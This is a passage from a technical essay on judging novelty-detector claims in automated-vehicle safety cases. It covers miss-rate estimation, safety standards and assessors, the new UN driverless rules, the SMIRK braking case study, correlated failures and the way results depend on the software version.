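With D = 95 per cent, F = 5 per cent and alarms on 5.09 per cent of scenes, ν is 0.1 per cent. But if F is really 5.05 per cent, ν is only 0.04 per cent. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the false alarm rate more than halves the developers' estimate of ν, because almost all the alarms are false.

Engineers can avoid this by reviewing the alarms and keeping only the real novelties. They can then sort these into types and apply Good-Turing. Suppose they find 30 singletons in 10,000 encounters, which gives 0.3 per cent. This estimate is too low because the detector misses some novelty. If it misses a quarter of encounters with every type, the engineers can divide by 0.75 and get 0.4 per cent. If it actually misses 60 per cent, the correct estimate is 0.75 per cent.

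The correction fails for a type that the detector always misses, as it might with white roofs. Such a type never enters the record, not even as a singleton, so the estimate leaves it out. Pal and colleagues make a similar argument about rare but valid states, noting that a system can have a low rate of out-of-distribution alarms and still have very little data for much of what it meets. Hazards that look ordinary, like the stopped school buses, do not show up in the alarm rate.

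Even a good detector may not shorten the road test, because measuring its miss rate also takes driving. Suppose developers drive 3 million kilometres with the detector switched off and have no hazardous event, which supports a λ of at most 1 per million kilometres. If the detector misses no more than 10 per cent of unknown hazards, and the car always responds safely to those it detects, the residual rate is at most 0.1 per million kilometres. Showing that rate without the detector would take 30 million kilometres, so the detector appears to save 27 million. But to show a miss rate below 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, developers need 29 unknown hazardous events, all of them caught. Collecting those takes about 29 million kilometres at one event per million kilometres, and longer if the events are rarer.

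Alarms are more useful for counting when developers combine them with another source. Suppose reviewed alarms reveal 40 hazardous events in a fleet's recordings, disagreements during silent testing reveal 30, and 12 events appear on both lists. The alarms caught 12 of the 30 events that silent testing found, or 40 per cent. If they caught the same share of all events, there were 40 / 0.4 = 100 events, and the two methods together found 58 of them. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations, marking the animals they catch and counting how many reappear in a second catch.

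This gives an estimated miss rate of 60 per cent for the detector on hazards that nobody chose for a test. The estimate assumes that the two methods miss events independently. If the human driver and the silent software also tend to miss hazards that the detector classifies as ordinary, both lists will lack those hazards, and the true total will be higher than 100.

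## How assessors treat detector performance claims

A developer who has measured a detector's miss rate must still persuade someone that the figure supports the safety case. That person may work for the manufacturer, an outside assessor or a government authority, and their requirements can differ.

### Who assesses

Internal reviewers have the most access. They can inspect the training images and rerun a test with another threshold, and they can recommend against release at the release review under Clause 12. But they work for the same company as the developers and often share their assumptions about what a car will encounter. Independent assessors are less likely to share those assumptions, but they see only what the manufacturer gives them, so they have to know what to ask for.

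In Europe, Japan and many other places, a type-approval authority decides whether a manufacturer may sell a type of vehicle. It can audit documents, witness tests and withhold approval. A new UN Regulation on automated driving sets competence requirements for these authorities. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, records that Switzerland asked in January 2026 whether the requirements apply to authorities that merely accept another country's approval. The United Kingdom's representative answered that they apply only to authorities that grant approvals. A country that accepts an approval therefore relies on another country's judgement of the evidence.

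In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Koopman and Widen explain that NHTSA acts when a vehicle breaks a federal standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, usually one the agency can link to a pattern of losses. NHTSA is therefore likely to examine a novelty detector only after something has gone wrong.

### What the standards ask for

Engineers disagree about whether ISO 21448 requires numbers. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, reads it as requiring quantitative acceptance criteria. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, describe the criteria as either qualitative or quantitative. Putze and colleagues found no clause on hazards, causes or test strategy that requires developers to quantify risk. An assessor who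 wants a detector's miss rate may therefore have to justify asking for it.

If the developer does provide a number, Burton treats it as only a proxy for the real failure rate, which depends on how often each input occurs in the ODD. Nobody knows those frequencies for a public road. Burton therefore wants developers to combine test results with other evidence, including evidence of how well runtime measures stop a model's errors from causing unsafe actions. One of Burton's examples is suppressing a model's output when the input is out-of-distribution.

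Assessors can also wrongly exempt a component because of its ISO 26262 rating. That standard grades the risk from malfunctions by severity, exposure and controllability, and the lowest grade, QM (quality management), calls for no special safety measures. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The function had a QM rating because the driver stays responsible. But if its perception software wrongly judges a road suitable, drivers may let go when they need to steer, so the function still has a SOTIF hazard. A novelty detector that wrongly accepts a scene as familiar could create a similar hazard.

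ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional document on AI in road vehicles from December 2024, complements both standards. It covers topics such as data, testing and measures during operation. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it recommends following its guidelines whenever a safety-critical component contains an AI model, particularly if the risk can be traced to the model's behaviour. Most novelty detectors are learned from data, so an assessor can apply the document to the detector as well as to the network it monitors.

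UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, is organised around the safety case. Koopman and Widen point out that it leaves the creators of the safety case to define what "safe" means and show they have achieved it. It provides long lists of prompts about exceptional conditions to keep them from overlooking things. It also strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle instead of accepting each one separately. A developer who follows that advice has to count the crashes that false alarms cause as well as those that correct alarms prevent. UL 4600 also has a section on safety performance indicators, which covers evidence from the road. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) summarises the standard's advice on these metrics as a strategy for collecting, evaluating and improving them.

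AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine learning, covers monitors in the most detail. Its six stages, from defining the scope to deployment, produce 34 pieces of documentation, including a log of the erroneous outputs that developers expect. In the deployment stage, developers argue that the system monitors erroneous inputs and outputs sufficiently and responds to them acceptably. Hodge and colleagues add that developers need an update strategy that specifies what the system does immediately after an alert, how engineers assess its impact and how they correct the problem. The vehicle should also log any violation of its safety requirements, since a violation could invalidate the safety case.

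### The new UN rules and the EU's own

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes them as built around a safety case and a safety management system. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two different agreements. The UN Regulation is for countries that use type approval, and the Global Technical Regulation can also serve countries that do not, such as the United States.

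Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that the manufacturer must provide structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, submit to audits of its safety management and monitor its vehicles in service. UN News (2026) adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. When the forum considered the drafts in March, Japan's representative explained that they rely more on the safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An authority is therefore likely to receive a novelty detector's miss rate as part of the manufacturer's argument, and must judge whether that argument is good.

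A draft guidance document is meant to help with that. It covers safety cases, the credibility of simulations, reportable events and compliance assessment. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it introduces no new obligations. A working party was still considering a revised version in September 2026.

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to take effect about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The earlier date may apply to the Global Technical Regulation and the later one to the UN Regulation, because a new UN Regulation normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies member countries. If so, authorities cannot yet grant approvals under the UN Regulation in December 2026. Countries that use the Global Technical Regulation must write it into national law. China is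 preparing a national regulation with additional detail, and the United States said in January that it would publish the draft for public comment.

The European Union has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. When issued, it covered vehicles built in small series. Cieslik and colleagues describe the draft as dividing test scenarios into nominal, critical and failure scenarios. The EU also takes part in the UN forum, and a Council of the EU document listed the UN Regulation among the proposals for the June vote.

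### What is public about practice

Much less is public about what assessors accept than about what the texts require. In 2023, Cieslik and colleagues found broad agreement on what to audit but no agreed method for arguing that an automated vehicle is safe enough. Companies had been reluctant to share their safety cases. Aurora, a developer of self-driving lorries, had published the framework of its case, but a framework does not show which miss rate an assessor accepted or what evidence supported it.

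Fear of liability is one reason for the secrecy. The researchers who built the open safety case described next found their industrial partners very reluctant to put their names to anything that could suggest they were responsible for a crash, and legal discussions could stall the work completely. The researchers eventually removed most of the information about which partner had contributed what.

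Crash investigations and recall reports are public, but they mostly describe systems that failed. Outsiders seldom see assessors question a detector's test results before release, so they can't easily tell how often assessors reject the results or narrow the claims based on them.

### The SMIRK safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case, including code and data, for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system. To their knowledge, it was the first of its kind. SMIRK brakes for pedestrians on simulated country roads. Its ODD is very narrow, covering only clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, and scenes with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

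The radar checks for an object that the car would hit within four seconds. The YOLOv5 network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks that part of the image. If the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004, the system treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake, leaving the driver in control.

A novelty alarm in SMIRK cancels braking, whereas an alarm from the safety cage in the motorway example makes the car stop. SMIRK's detector supports a requirement to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data, because braking for a "ghost" can be fatal and the driver can do little about it. The detector was never meant to find unknown hazards. If YOLOv5 mistook an overturned lorry for a pedestrian, a correct novelty alarm would cancel the braking. The researchers assume that other systems in the car handle other obstacles.

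The test data contain eight simulated people and five simple shapes. The developers trained and tuned the system with three of the people and the cylinder. Their internal tests used two more people, as well as the sphere and the cone. Engineers who had not worked on the model then led a separate verification with a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, the cube and the pyramid.

| Measure | Limit | YOLOv5 alone | With the autoencoder |
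|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The autoencoder reduces SMIRK's rate of false detections from above the limit to well below it. With the autoencoder, the system rejected every shape within 80 metres. According to the verification, SMIRK met all its requirements.

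An assessor could use the last row to challenge that conclusion. The written requirement is that, in 99 per cent of five-frame sequences, the system must not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame. That permits 1 per cent of sequences to fail, but the results use a limit of 3 per cent. SMIRK with its autoencoder meets the 3 per cent limit but not the written one, whereas YOLOv5 without the autoencoder meets both.

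The autoencoder also has a drawback that the averages do not show. Within 80 metres it removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones, or nine correct detections for every false one. The published breakdown by pedestrian type shows that 2,546 of those 2,762 were of the construction worker, a pedestrian unlike anyone in the training data. The number of images in which the system missed him rose from 54 to 2,600, while for the businesswoman it rose only from 74 to 87.

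All the lost detections were within 50 metres. Each person appeared in the same set of scenarios, so the construction worker should account for about a third of the pedestrian images within that range. If so, the system missed him in roughly 9 per cent of them, above the 7 per cent limit for all pedestrians together. Borg and colleagues report separate figures for men, women and children, but single out children as the most troublesome group.

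In simulated drives, the complete system braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead of the car. The system never braked in the 13 scenarios that used a shape instead of a pedestrian. Repeating the scenarios with small random changes produced no failures.

These results are weak evidence of how the detector handles unfamiliar objects in general. Developers set aside four kinds of shape for testing. Even if those were a random sample of all unfamiliar kinds, a detector that rejected all four could still, at 95 per cent confidence, fail on up to 53 per cent of kinds.

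Borg and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They have not systematically analysed how the safety case would carry over to a real vehicle, and they say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in one. Their simulated scenes contain only what they put there, so the non-pedestrian examples have very little variety. All the shapes share one simplified radar signature, and better signatures might have changed the results.

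They recorded in their log of erroneous behaviour that the autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, so they switched it off below 10 metres. They had also tried scoring the whole image, which looked promising for nightfall or heavy fog, but a shape on the road changed the score too little to be noticed. An assessor of the motorway car could ask for the same kind of log, especially the distances at which the car's detector does not work.

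### When the network and the detector fail together

Developers sometimes present a detector as a second line of defence and multiply the two failure rates. Suppose the object detector fails in 10 per cent of hazardous encounters and the novelty detector stays silent in 5 per cent. Multiplying gives 0.5 per cent, or 5 in 1,000. The correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(network fails) × P(detector silent, given that the network fails)

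The second factor equals 5 per cent only if the detector is no more likely to stay silent when the network fails than when it works. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters the network fails 100 times and the detector is silent 50 times, 40 of them when the network fails. The second factor is then 40 per cent, and both fail in 4 per cent of encounters, eight times the 0.5 per cent obtained by multiplying the two separate rates. Those rates are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 50 joint failures in 1,000 encounters.

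Shared features are an obvious cause, since a flaw in them can make both components miss the white roof. SMIRK's autoencoder is a separate network, but it learned from the same images as YOLOv5. It also receives only the parts of an image where YOLOv5 has found a pedestrian, so it cannot help when YOLOv5 misses one.

Even two components with nothing in common can fail together because some scenes are hard for both. In the next table, the errors are independent within clear weather and within fog.

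| Conditions | Share of encounters | Network fails | Detector silent | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Fog | 10% | 82% | 41% | 33.6% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 5% | 3.4% |

The overall rates are again 10 and 5 per cent, but both components fail in 3.4 per cent of encounters, almost seven times the 0.5 per cent obtained by multiplying the two rates. Separate training data would not remove this effect. Giving the detector a different sensor might, if fog affects that sensor less.

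An assessor can ask developers to run both components on the same encounters and count how often both fail. This avoids multiplying their separate failure rates, which would assume that the failures are independent, but the count still covers only the hazards in the test.

There is one well-known case in which multiplication is justified. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, consider a safety system with two channels, A and B, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is complicated and presumably contains faults, so its developers can claim only a failure probability, p_A. Channel B is so simple, and so thoroughly analysed, that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail on any demand. Let p_B be the probability that it is not perfect. Then

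P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The bound holds because whether B is perfect is fixed by its design and does not depend on which demand arrives. If A fails on 10 per cent of demands and there is a 1 per cent chance that B is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a randomly chosen demand is at most 0.1 per cent.

The assessor also has to account for uncertainty in p_A and p_B. If the same misunderstanding of the requirements could make both higher than believed, multiplying the best estimates gives too low a result. Littlewood and Rushby show how to add an allowance for this.

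A novelty detector does not qualify as channel B. Once it has missed one input that it should have flagged, it is known to be imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is just p_A. The developer gets no credit for the detector under this argument. A simple rule that brakes whenever the radar detects a stationary object within stopping distance is a better candidate, if its false alarms are tolerable. Channel A could then consist of the cameras, the object detector and the novelty detector.

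### A result belongs to one version

Manufacturers retrain their networks often, and a detector's old test results may not apply to the new version. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* shows how large the change can be. Jens Henriksson and colleagues trained four networks on the small images in CIFAR-10. They saved a version of each network after every tenth pass through the training data, along with its most accurate version, and tested three detectors on every saved version.

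More accurate networks generally had better detectors, at least on the two sets of real images. But among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the AUROC varied by as much as 10 per cent on one set of unfamiliar images and 20 per cent on the other. Among networks with more than 95 per cent accuracy, detectors set to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar images also rejected from about 45 to 72 per cent of familiar ones. The usual training figures did not indicate which versions would detect unfamiliar images well.

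Poor tuning may explain some of the variation, since the researchers did not adjust the settings of two of the detectors for each version. But the softmax score has no such settings and also varied, so tuning cannot explain all of it.

The choice of network also mattered. On images of random noise, which a person could easily tell from photographs, the softmax score had an AUROC of 99 per cent with DenseNet-121 but 33 per cent with VGG16. The second figure is worse than guessing, which means the detector usually rated noise as more familiar than real pictures.

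The experiment used small images and older networks, so the exact ranges may not carry over to a car. It still gives assessors a good reason to treat the network, detector and threshold as one item with one version number. The developer should repeat the detector test whenever any of the three changes, even if the network's own accuracy stays the same. If one version misses 5 per cent of novel encounters and another, equally accurate, misses 20 per cent, the developer cannot assume that the next update will miss only 5 per cent. It would also help to train the network several times from different random starting points and report the worst result as well as the average.

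### Rewriting "detects 95% of unknown hazards"

Suppose the safety case for the motorway car claims that its novelty detector "detects 95% of unknown hazards". An assessor would question almost every word. "Detects" could mean an alarm in one frame, perhaps too late to brake. The 95% may be the rate in the test sample, with no allowance for chance. The developers chose the test inputs, so those inputs were not "unknown", and "hazards" may only mean unfamiliar images. The claim also omits the false alarm rate, so nobody can tell whether the car could use the detector.

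The claims in the table below are narrower, and evidence could support each of them. They all cover one version of the software, in daylight on dry motorways. The figures assume that encounters are independent and use a 95 per cent confidence level.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The detector raises an alarm at least 99 metres away in 95% of encounters with deer, 95% with boxes and 95% with lost tyres | For each kind of object, 59 encounters with no late or missing alarm, or 93 with one |
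| The detector flags 95% of the kinds of obstacle on a list that an outside team wrote and kept secret | A random sample of 59 kinds from the list, all flagged |
| The object detector and the novelty detector fail together in no more than 1% of encounters like those in the test | 299 encounters with no joint failure |
| The detector flags at least 76% of hazardous encounters of the sort that silent testing finds | Recordings of 30 such encounters that nobody used for training or tuning, with 27 flagged |
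| The car, with its detector, behaves hazardously less than once every 10 million kilometres | 30 million kilometres without hazardous behaviour, in the conditions that customers will meet |

The first three claims also need a false alarm rate, measured at the same threshold on ordinary driving, because a detector that constantly raises alarms could otherwise satisfy all three. The fourth has the same problem, but the fifth does not, because needless braking counts as hazardous behaviour.

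The fourth claim is the closest to the original because nobody chose the hazards for the test. The detector flagged 90 per cent of the sample, but the claimed rate is only 76 per cent because 30 encounters are too few to rule out a much worse detector. The claim also excludes any hazard that silent testing overlooks. Claiming 95 per cent would require at least 59 such encounters, all flagged by the detector.

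Only the fifth claim covers every kind of unknown hazard in the ODD, and it is not a claim about the detector's performance. The evidence for it is the number of kilometres driven, although the car may pass because of the detector. If the developers cannot drive that far with one version, they can still make the other four claims, and the assessor has to decide how much to infer from those claims about hazards that are in none of the tests.
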